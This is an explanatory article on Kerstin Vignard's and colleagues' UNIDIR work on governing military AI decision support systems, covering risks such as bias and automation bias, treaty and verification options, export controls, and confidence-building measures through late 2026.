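# Kerstin Vignard on governing AI in international security

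## Who is Kerstin Vignard, and why does she look beyond autonomous weapons?

Kerstin Vignard is a specialist in international security policy who worked at the United Nations for about 25 years, most of that time at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR is an autonomous, voluntarily funded research body in Geneva that helps governments think through weapons and security questions. She and UNIDIR both work on arms control, which covers agreed limits on weapons or military conduct, from binding treaties to voluntary steps that reduce the risk of war. Most of her work there concerned autonomous weapons and cyber security. She has also written about AI software that helps officers decide what to attack, a use of AI that diplomats long left aside.

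She came to the field more or less by chance. She was considering a career in public health when a placement in Geneva let her watch states negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to *What's in a Name?* (2018), a profile by the Maxwell School, where she took her master's degree. She found a job at UNIDIR and eventually became Deputy to the Director. From 2013 to 2018 she set up and led its work on weaponised autonomy. She also led the teams that supported the UN's groups of governmental experts on cyber security, in which experts named by states discuss the issue and try to agree on a report.

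Her later career is less certain. The Org's *Kerstin Vignard*, a profile on a site that publishes organisation charts, lists her as a senior analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory since October 2021. It also lists a non-resident fellowship at UNIDIR and a research post at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes the institute as a joint venture of the laboratory and the university's engineering school. The Org's profile is undated and cites no source, so her present post remains unconfirmed.

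### From the weapon to the decision behind it

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and Vignard's team at UNIDIR worked to move those talks forward. She told the Maxwell School that "killer robots" and similar terms used in the talks were unhelpful, because autonomy is a characteristic that almost any function of a system can have, from navigation to the choice of a target. For her, the question was "which of these functions should remain under human control?" That question is a reason to look beyond the weapon, since much of the work of choosing a target happens earlier, in software that does not fire weapons.

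Such software is usually called a military decision support system, meaning an AI system that classifies, predicts or recommends while a human makes the decision. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) asked whether arms control could help govern these systems. The colleagues were David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador. The four are jointly responsible for the report's views, which are not those of its publisher, UNIDIR.

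Their premise is that AI is an enabling technology, like electricity or the steam engine, and not a weapon. Its military uses range from tasks that companies also use it for, such as translation and logistics, to weapons and offensive cyber operations. They focus on the uses in between, where software sorts intelligence, predicts what an adversary will do or helps people choose targets.

The premise largely explains why so few people were watching decision support. Arms control negotiators had concentrated on particular weapons, partly because inspectors can monitor a physical object with some accuracy. Decision support was not classed as a weapon, so it stayed off the agenda, and having a human make the final decision seemed to resolve the legal and ethical worries that autonomous weapons raise. Because of the same classification, armies fit decision support into existing workflows, often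 outside the procurement procedures for weapons, and rarely give it the same oversight and testing. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage could therefore reach a command post with fewer checks than the missile an officer fires based on its output.

The premise that AI is not a weapon also leaves it unclear what an agreement would limit, and Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that the subject reopens the question of what an "arm" is. They propose a mix of tools, led by voluntary ones. "Decision support" is also a broad label. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate or recommend targets, because each brings its own difficulties. One part of the 2020 diagnosis is now out of date, because the UN General Assembly has since passed resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain as a whole. EuroDIG's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon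 Systems* (2025) lists it beside the resolutions on autonomous weapons.

### How decision support goes wrong

Persi Paoli and colleagues sort the risks by whether they arise from the technology, the people who use it or the environment in which armies deploy it.

On the technology, they start from tasks that AI did well in 2020 and that have clear answers, such as detecting a dog in an image or winning a game of Go. Identifying a tank seems similar, but a commander often needs to know whether a target is hostile, and that category has no sharp boundary. One observer may see an act as hostile that another, who knows the local customs, sees as helpful. The software has to give one label, and the officer who reads it may never learn that another reading was available.

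Bias is a second weakness of the technology. A policing algorithm that learns from racially biased policing will reproduce that bias in its predictions. Designers can correct for this, but reducing a moral bias often means accepting a larger statistical one. The problem is worse in war, because data from a conflict zone are rarely representative and conditions may change after the data are collected.

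AI is also opaque, because deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, produces models that neither users nor developers can readily understand. Researchers can probe such models, but they need close access, and armies tend to prefer secrecy. The authors call opaque models inside opaque organisations "double black boxes". Outside reviewers already examine algorithms that civilian agencies use in child welfare or the courts, but the authors think such review is unlikely to work for many military systems.

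A military's use of AI can stay secret for years. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that, among other things, trains algorithms to detect objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the programme's part in a 2019 strike in Syria became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and that the number of US strikes its algorithms have aided is still classified.

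Automation bias leads users to accept an output without question, while algorithmic aversion leads them to reject it because it came from an algorithm. Persi Paoli and colleagues sensibly call for research on the interface between human and machine and for the education of operators, but a course that warns officers against one error may push them towards the other. Officers need to trust a system in proportion to its reliability on the task at hand, which an army cannot know without testing the software.

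The third group of risks comes from the environment, which in war includes an enemy who wants the system to fail. Researchers have altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle, and have used a few pieces of tape to make a stop sign register as a yield sign. People often cannot see that anything is wrong. An adversary who controls an area could similarly feed false signals to a system that monitors it, which might kill civilians or cause friendly fire. The concern has grown since. A RAND Europe study, in a poster that UNIDIR (2026) published, concludes that every military AI capability is also a new attack surface, and that current governance focuses on technical fixes such as testing at the expense of resilience and containing escalation.

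Systems can also fail together when each works as designed. The authors' example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another and executed orders at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. US stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Similar interactions could occur among the systems of one army, between allies or between adversaries, and too fast for anyone to intervene. However, the trading algorithms placed their own orders, whereas decision support by definition has a person between the recommendation and the act. The comparison therefore holds only to the extent that, in practice, that person passes recommendations along without much thought.

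### Escalation that nobody intended

The authors measure these risks against four objectives of arms control. Stability means removing incentives to attack first, preventing accidental war and making escalation less likely. Safety means reducing the risks of military operations. Legality means compatibility with international law, in particular humanitarian and human rights law. Efficacy means that those concerned have enough incentive to carry out the measures.

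Persi Paoli and colleagues hold that all four still apply to systems that are not weapons. The difficulty with legality is that a commander cannot transfer accountability to a machine, yet may have acted on an analysis that nobody present could check. The difficulty with efficacy is that the same code and chips have civilian and military uses, so a measure has to give companies and researchers, as well as states, a reason to comply.

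Their most interesting claim is that AI blurs the line between safety and stability. With physical systems, people associate safety with accidents and stability with escalation, which they tend to assume is deliberate because humans make the decisions. But suppose an AI system misclassifies an exercise as preparation for an attack, the other side's system detects the response, and each staff acts on what its screen shows. The result is a real crisis that neither government chose. Measures that influence intentions, such as threats of retaliation, do little to prevent such a failure. Testing and quick communication between the two sides might do more.

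One can fairly object that the line was never as clear as this suggests. The authors' definition of stability includes preventing accidental war, and arms controllers worried about accidents long before machine learning. The claim is stronger if it is about degree. As officers hand more of the assessment to systems they do not understand, an observer can infer less about a government's intentions from what its forces do.

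### Does it help that a human still decides?

Persi Paoli and colleagues grant that bad information has always led to bad decisions, but they argue that the danger grows when officers offload much of the assessment to a system whose limits they do not know. They had already raised this concern when the US admiral Brad Cooper publicly gave an assurance in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he added that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds.

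The following example is an illustration made up for the present purpose, and neither it nor its numbers come from the 2020 report. A system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile. It detects 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The number of alarms is then

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 9,980 = 19 + 499 = 518,

of which 19, or about 3.7%, are real. An officer who has heard that the system is "95% accurate" and approves every alarm will be wrong 26 times out of 27.

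If a careful reviewer approves all the real targets and rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, about 50 harmless vehicles still get through, along with 19 hostile ones. For the hits to outnumber the errors, the reviewer would have to reject more than 96% of the false alarms, quite possibly while looking at the same blurred image that the software misclassified. The system is still useful as a filter, because it narrows the officer's search from one hostile vehicle in 500 to one in 27. It becomes dangerous when people treat an alarm as confirmation that a vehicle is hostile, and whether they do depends a good deal on how much time they have.

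Recent practice raises doubts about whether people will have enough time to consider each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the Maven Smart System, the platform that gathers Project Maven's data feeds in one display. In 2022, 20 soldiers used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. The drop from 2,000 people to 20 is a measure of labour, not accuracy. If the flow of targets stayed the same, each person would now answer for a hundred times as many.

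Witnesses raised the same worry before a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, whom Oliverio (2026) quotes in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to Mysyshyn, the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. An undated note by the Royal Australian Air Force offers some evidence on the other side, describing a US exercise in which human judgement complemented AI target recommendations. But an exercise lacks much of the pressure that Mysyshyn had in mind.

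In 2019, US special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when, by Shabibi's account, Maven's algorithm detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim of harm. A human made the decision to attack, and the software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine whether the vehicle was hostile.

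Because a single case cannot show a pattern, Shabibi looked for one in Somalia, in an investigation that also appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of that rise corresponds to the increase in strikes, but deaths per strike also increased, from about 0.39 to 0.52.

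These figures are evidence against the claim that AI made targeting cleaner, but only weak evidence that AI made it worse, because the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so nobody outside it can separate the effect of the software from that of the new rules.

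## Which treaties, controls and principles could govern military AI?

In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues did not expect states to negotiate a single treaty on the military use of AI in the foreseeable future. They ruled out no tool in principle, but thought "softer" tools, such as norms, standards and voluntary transparency, had better prospects in the short term because AI is intangible, civilians and armies use the same technology, companies hold much of the expertise, and relations between the major powers were deteriorating. They acknowledged that softer tools are hard to verify and enforce. States have agreed no such treaty since. The softer tools have made some progress, but several of the states that resist binding rules have also begun to vote against voluntary ones.

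### The cyber precedent

Their main evidence came from the cyber security talks. Russia sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998, and from 2004 the UN convened a series of expert groups, which Vignard's teams supported. Two decades of talks produced no binding agreement. States had not settled what a "cyber weapon" is, nobody had designed a convincing way to monitor compliance, and many governments opposed a binding instrument. The General Assembly did agree in 2015 that 11 voluntary norms should guide how states behave. States also affirmed that existing international law applies to cyber operations.

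The parallel with decision support is close because both consist of code that is easy to copy and hard to define. But it does not show which obstacle mattered most. If it was the difficulty of definition and monitoring, a treaty on military AI would face the same difficulty in any political climate. If it was opposition from particular governments, the forecast holds only as long as those governments keep their current policies.

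### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missiles, track shipments of raw material and check an inventory, but they have little to count in a targeting model, and its owner can alter it after they leave. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how anyone could verify a system without an agreed international standard for how explainable or predictable it should be.

The four authors draw on biological weapons control, where a laboratory may use the same equipment for vaccines or for weapons. States parties to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, which evaluated 21 possible ways of checking compliance over four sessions. It concluded that some of these measures, used together, could make it easier to tell prohibited activities from permitted ones. The four authors infer that verifying intangible technology would resemble risk assessment backed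 by spot checks more than the strict accounting that nuclear inspectors do.

They also conclude that verification is possible where it rests on a well-established binding treaty. VEREX is weak support for this, because the group assessed measures without putting them into force, and later negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. AI presents a further difficulty because nobody has a right to inspect without a treaty, and governments are reluctant to sign a treaty they cannot verify.

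### Extending legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to check that new weapons, means or methods of warfare are lawful. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states could agree to count decision support among the "means or methods". A targeting program would then have to pass a legal review, preferably early in its development, and militaries could no longer introduce it into command posts as ordinary office software.

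This is probably their best proposal, because it only requires states to agree on how to interpret a duty that most of them have already accepted. But each state runs its own review, often in secret, so other states learn neither the result nor the evidence behind it. The United States is also not a party to the protocol, although it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

AI is also harder to test than a conventional weapon. Because it is sensitive to context, civilian developers run long field trials, such as driving driverless cars through city traffic with a human overseer. An army has no equivalent way to rehearse a war. A reviewer might reasonably find that a program for detecting vehicles can be used lawfully, but no review can settle in advance whether an officer will use it lawfully on a particular night, because that depends on its error rate in those conditions and the time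 available to check.

### Controlling exports

Export controls limit who can obtain a technology. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on sensitive dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its control lists, partly because of the danger to human rights. Critics warned that the broad definitions also covered the testing tools security researchers use to find vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. In December 2019 members agreed to tighten controls on software for offensive military cyber operations, and companies and technical experts again objected. A rule on targeting algorithms would face the same problem, since its drafters would have to define the difference between software that tracks tanks and software that tracks lorries.

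Hardware is easier to define. Persi Paoli and colleagues list AI chips, the technology for making them and cloud infrastructure as possible points of control. They also cite a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, which suggests that restricting chips alone gives the targeted country a reason to build its own chip industry, and that doing so is much harder if the equipment for making chips is restricted first. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has revised the rules several times since.

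Even an export control with no loopholes would restrain only countries that lack the technology. The United States could still use its own chips for targeting however it liked, and China could still use any chips it made itself.

### Directives, standards and certificates

A government can also set rules for its own forces. The authors suggest modelling these on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which defines terms, assigns responsibilities and gives guidelines for review and testing. It was the first public national directive on autonomy, and it shaped the terms of the CCW talks and the positions of some other states. A similar directive for decision support would set out who is responsible for a system from development to use and how much human involvement it requires. The authors recommend that governments re-examine such a directive regularly, perhaps every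 five years, to check that it still fits the technology and has no unacceptable side effects.

They also proposed that the CCW draft a model directive for states to copy, much as model laws helped states carry out the UN Firearms Protocol. The expert group's later mandate instead gave priority to the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023 under the same title, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". A directive is flawed as a restraint because the government that issues it can rewrite it.

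Technical standards would give armies a common vocabulary. Persi Paoli and colleagues imagine a crisis in which one side states that the AI in a system meets a given standard of explainability, and the other side immediately knows what that means. They point out that International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards began as voluntary and became legal or commercial requirements in some countries. In 2020, however, the AI standards under development were too immature to certify military decision support. A standard would also calm a crisis only if the other side believed the claim of compliance, so the problem of verification would remain.

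The authors sketch a certification process with five parts:

- Developers consult the people who will use the system, and those who will act on its output, early enough to establish that it meets a real need.
- Red teams, meaning testers who play the enemy, attack it.
- Everyone in the chain of command who decides whether and how to deploy it learns its capabilities and limits, including those who will never operate it.
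- The certificate specifies the permitted uses.
- Certification continues after deployment, because both the system and its surroundings change.

The fourth part would have been relevant to the raid in Syria in which Maven's algorithm detected a vehicle. A certificate could have given the ground commander written notice that the software finds vehicles but does not assess whether they are hostile. Nobody can know whether he would have acted differently. The sketch leaves open who would issue the certificate. An army that certified its own software would have an interest in the result, and an outsider would need access that the army usually refuses.

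### Recalls and switches

Other controls act on the software itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues consider requiring suppliers of military AI to block an application with a known bug until users have installed a patch, much as carmakers recall models with a dangerous defect. But many AI applications keep changing as they take in new data, so to notice a fault promptly, the supplier would have to constantly monitor how an army uses the product, which few armies would welcome in wartime.

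Engineers could also build in switches that install updates, call off a mission, send units back to base or shut the system down. A simple rule could trigger them, such as "if this sensor fails, stop". An automatic rule removes the risk of panic, but it works only if the system detects the trigger, and a system that an enemy has deceived may not. Under the proposal, human operators could therefore use the switches too.

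Switches seem better suited to drones than to decision support. A drone that returns to base is usually safe, but a staff that loses its targeting software mid-battle must fall back on methods it may no longer practise. If an enemy learned how to trigger the switch, the safeguard would become a target.

### When do principles matter?

By 2020 Google, Microsoft, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and many others had published responsible AI principles, which are meant to guide how AI is built and used. Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that most of these documents share similar themes, including reliability, fairness and accountability. They say principles begin to matter when an organisation turns them into working rules. Their example is the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and planned to turn them into guidelines on procurement,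 safeguards, risk mitigation and training.

The principle of "reliability", for instance, constrains nobody if it is only stated. It would constrain a supplier if the contract required a count of false alarms for every real target, measured on poor drone footage. It would help an officer if a training course explained that number.

The four authors also call such commitments an underused tool in multilateral security talks, where states could compare how they implement them. (Publishing national rules to build trust is a separate use.) They suggest starting with the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW states endorsed in 2019, which states might extend to decision support.

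This may not go far, because states can agree on a phrase and still disagree about what it obliges them to do. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe how most states in the CCW group came to endorse "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. Austria and Pakistan held that humanitarian law already requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance but denied that it was an existing legal requirement. That disagreement matters most to a commander who wants to know what is forbidden.

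### What states have done since 2020

Decision support, once a neglected subject, received particular attention from policymakers in 2025 because of reported uses of AI in war, especially in Gaza and Ukraine, according to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a short summary of the same chapter.

Much of the early activity took place outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of them in The Hague in 2023. That year the United States led a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first summit commissioned an independent body, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), to draft recommendations for governments and others. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a Security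 Council debate in September 2025. The third summit was due that month but was postponed to February 2026. Some contributors to a UN consultation found such initiatives useful but feared they would fragment the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts.

The UN's own process began in December 2024 with General Assembly resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier, which suggests that many governments had not yet formed a position. Guterres recommended a dedicated and inclusive process. The Assembly responded in December 2025 with resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner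 and Cleobury (2026) count the recent UN discussions as an additional forum for military AI.

Resolution 80/58 passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had led a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI two years earlier, yet it opposed a resolution whose practical effect was three days of talks. The vote does not revoke the declaration, and it may have had several causes. Bruun and colleagues attribute a US reversal on the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution partly to the change of administration. The US vote on 80/58 is still some evidence against the hope that soft measures avoid the resistance that treaties meet.

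The talks on autonomous weapons, which were the most advanced, gave states a real opportunity to test the forecast. The CCW's expert group had a mandate for 2024–26 to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Support grew for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and for limits on the rest, and in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations. A year later, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' resistance had put agreement in doubt. The expert group did adopt a report, but in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described it as heavily watered down. That article comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

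The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. Løvold's account of the last night draws partly on what delegates said in the hallways. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, describes the outcome as a pledge, weakened by Russia's opposition, to hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years.

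So the forecast has held, and with room to spare. Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would probably have left out decision support.

### Would binding rules restrain the major powers?

Many governments think that voluntary commitments are not enough. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and she included "AI in the targeting cycle" in the technology already on the battlefield. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations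 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

These statements rest on the argument that a voluntary principle is weakest when a government most wants to break it, because each government judges its own conduct. Consensus has a similar effect on the talks, because under CCW rules a single state can block an agreement. Løvold quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, as saying that the consensus principle had led to "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

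Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote their report six years before these complaints, but it contains parts of an answer. They presented soft tools as more attainable than a treaty for now, not as equal to one. Binding treaties can fail too. The United States and Russia accused each other of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended in 2019. Meanwhile, a few like-minded states could adopt voluntary norms on their own. Others might follow, and the norms might harden over time, as the ISO standards did.

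The last part of this reply is weak when applied to the major powers. Commercial standards can become binding in practice because customers refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate, but no customer can put that pressure on the Russian or American army.

Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now look outside the CCW. They could turn to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either convention. A treaty on that model would bind its members more firmly than a declaration, but it would probably not include the countries that most worry its supporters.

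Legal review may offer some binding force without a new agreement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to review new weapons, and any of them could start applying that duty to decision support now, without Russia's consent.

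## What could confidence-building measures do?

A government that reviews its targeting software in private may satisfy the law, but its rivals still do not know what the software does or how far officers trust it. Confidence-building measures address this through voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that lower mistrust and the risk of unintended conflict. A state can take these steps alone, with one rival or within a group. The parties need not like each other or even rule out war, as long as none of them wants a war to start by mistake.

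The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position after the Cuban Missile Crisis. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the modern practice to what they did next. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their naval vessels and provided for regular consultation.

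In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce any exercise of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead, and to accept a limited number of inspections. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe it as the first set of binding, verifiable confidence-building measures, though the commitment was political, not legal. The Vienna Document of 1990 added annual exchanges of military information, evaluation visits and talks about defence planning.

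These measures work by changing what an observer can infer. A general who sees tanks gathering across the border cannot tell whether they are preparing for an exercise or an attack. If the neighbour announced an exercise six weeks earlier and inspectors find roughly what the notice described, the harmless explanation becomes more likely. Once notices are routine, a large unannounced movement is a warning.

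Software can't be watched the way a column of tanks can, so the regional bodies that adapted these measures to cyber security focused on communication and sharing documents. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) name national contact points, consult each other to avoid misperceptions and share their strategies and policies.

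Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent such clashes, but both sides generally kept to a rule against firearms, which CNAS thinks probably reduced the number of deaths. CNAS is more pessimistic about cyberspace, where it doubts that the United States, China and Russia have clearly shared interests.

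Persi Paoli and colleagues adopt the OSCE's list of 11 characteristics of successful measures, of which three matter most for AI. A measure should be reciprocal, so that one party's step leads to a similar step by the other, though not necessarily at once. It should be incremental, because small steps build the trust needed for harder ones. It should also be verifiable, which is the hardest of the three to achieve for AI because a government can publish a good test procedure without following it.

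### Measures for governments, companies and scientists

The four authors' most widely useful proposal is that each government publish its national rules on decision support. A government could release its policies and directives, its procedures for testing and for managing data, and how its lawyers review a system, but not the results of those reviews. Rivals would learn what standard its systems have to meet, and governments without rules would have a model to copy.

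This offers little reassurance, because a description of a test does not reveal whether a program passed it. Still, a published procedure gives other governments something specific to ask about. CNAS also sees a domestic benefit in public principles, because officials who want more caution can cite them in arguments with colleagues.

Persi Paoli and colleagues cite the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, whose parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information on their biological activities, as an example of confidence-building between governments. They say the exchange works well, though for most of its history fewer than half of the parties filed the annual forms. Military AI has no convention to which states could attach a similar exchange, so contacts remain ad hoc, in bilateral talks or on the margins of bodies such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

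The authors want such talks to continue even if they stay very general, because the working relationships they create often matter more than what is discussed. Middle powers, industry groups and civil society organisations could bring the major military powers together and mediate between them. The Netherlands and South Korea have since done roughly this through the REAIM summits.

Companies could disclose how they develop, test and integrate their systems, and what those systems can and cannot do. They need not wait for a government to require it. An army buying a vehicle-detection program, for example, would benefit directly from learning that the supplier never tested it on footage taken in dust or at dusk.

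Scientists could start building confidence before a company develops an application commercially or an army fully adopts it. They could exchange unclassified work on the risks of particular military uses, at dedicated conferences or through prizes whose scoring rewards international cooperation. Persi Paoli and colleagues think this kind of contact may suffer less from bad relations between governments. They also discuss a suggestion for a neutral international research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where researchers from rival countries could work on AI safety and absorb common norms.

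Their model for students is the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which undergraduate teams design, build and test biological systems. Teams have to consider the safety and security of their designs, and so learn about the rules against biological weapons. Organizers of an AI contest could likewise ask entrants how their inventions might affect international security.

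The iGEM idea is cheap and could reach people who will build future AI systems, but it would take years to have an effect. A CERN for AI would cost far more, and the analogy is weak because particle physics at CERN has little direct military value, whereas research that makes AI more reliable can also make a targeting system more reliable.

### Why would rivals cooperate?

Persi Paoli and colleagues blame some of the secrecy on talk of an "AI arms race", which encourages each side to keep its work closed and to deploy early to be first. This may put unsafe systems into service. They would rather governments pursue AI that is more reliable, better integrated and easier to explain. Every army wants that for its own reasons, so rivals could develop standards together whatever each intends to use its systems for.

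In 2021, CNAS considered fears of an arms race overblown because military spending on AI was modest and looked like the routine adoption of computers. But it feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which countries cut testing short because they expect others to do so.

Whether reassurance can stop such a race depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general values the outcome at 3 if both armies test their software properly, 2 if only the rival does, 1 if neither does and 0 if only the general's own army does. If the rival tests with probability p, the two choices are worth

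testing: 3p
rushing: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1.

Testing is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival tests, is above one half, so a measure that makes the rival's testing more credible can change the decision. But if rushing while the rival tests is worth 4 instead of 2, rushing is worth 3p + 1 and testing is worth 3p. Rushing is then better at every value of p, so reassurance doesn't change the decision.

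In peacetime an army probably gains little by fielding a faulty program a year early. As CNAS points out, the pressure to rush is strongest just before and during wars, and that is when the higher figure becomes plausible. So the incentive argument seems sound for the years before a conflict but weak once it starts.

### What openness gives away

A military planner might still refuse to describe how an army tests its software, because the description would show an enemy which conditions the army has neglected. CNAS worries more that the enemy will copy the method and field better systems. A government would then have to decide whether a rival's AI is more dangerous when it works or when it fails.

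Whether a state wants a rival's AI to work depends on how it is used. Both sides are in danger if one side's early-warning system mistakes an exercise for an attack, so each has reason to want the other's system to work. In a conventional battle, an army may be content for the enemy's targeting software to fail, although the failure could harm nearby civilians. CNAS suggests that states share the outline of their testing process without technical details. The United States already does something similar by urging other states to conduct legal reviews of weapons without releasing its own reviews.

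Cheating is harder to deal with. CNAS's best answer is to write rules about behaviour that outsiders can see. It proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the 1972 naval agreement, with rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft. Other navies can't read a drone's code, but they can see whether it keeps its distance or fires only after someone fires on it. Other ideas include marking such systems with lights or radio signals, keeping them out of some disputed areas, and requiring human control of every decision to launch nuclear weapons. CNAS offers all of these as options for study, not recommendations.

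These proposals add commitments that a rival could see a state break, which Persi Paoli and colleagues' list mostly lacks. But they work poorly for decision support. Other governments can't observe a program that ranks targets on a screen in a command post. They see only the strike, which looks the same whether an officer considered it for an hour or for four seconds.

In *AI and International Security* (2023), the UNIDIR researcher Ioana Puscas classified the risks that confidence-building measures would have to address into two groups. The technological risks are safety failures, deliberate attacks on AI systems and mistakes in how people use them. The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Puscas does not yet propose measures, but the classification is useful for choosing them. A hotline may help when one side has misread the other, but it will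 not stop an armed group from using AI to develop a weapon.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and China held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

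Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The Chinese text, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized".

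These steps are reciprocal and suitably small, but the incident channel is still vague. In mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel may not cover targeting software, since economic officials held the preparatory talks on early warnings (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*) and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of warnings about incidents involving each side's models. The planned military memorandum may matter more for a false alarm in a command post. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

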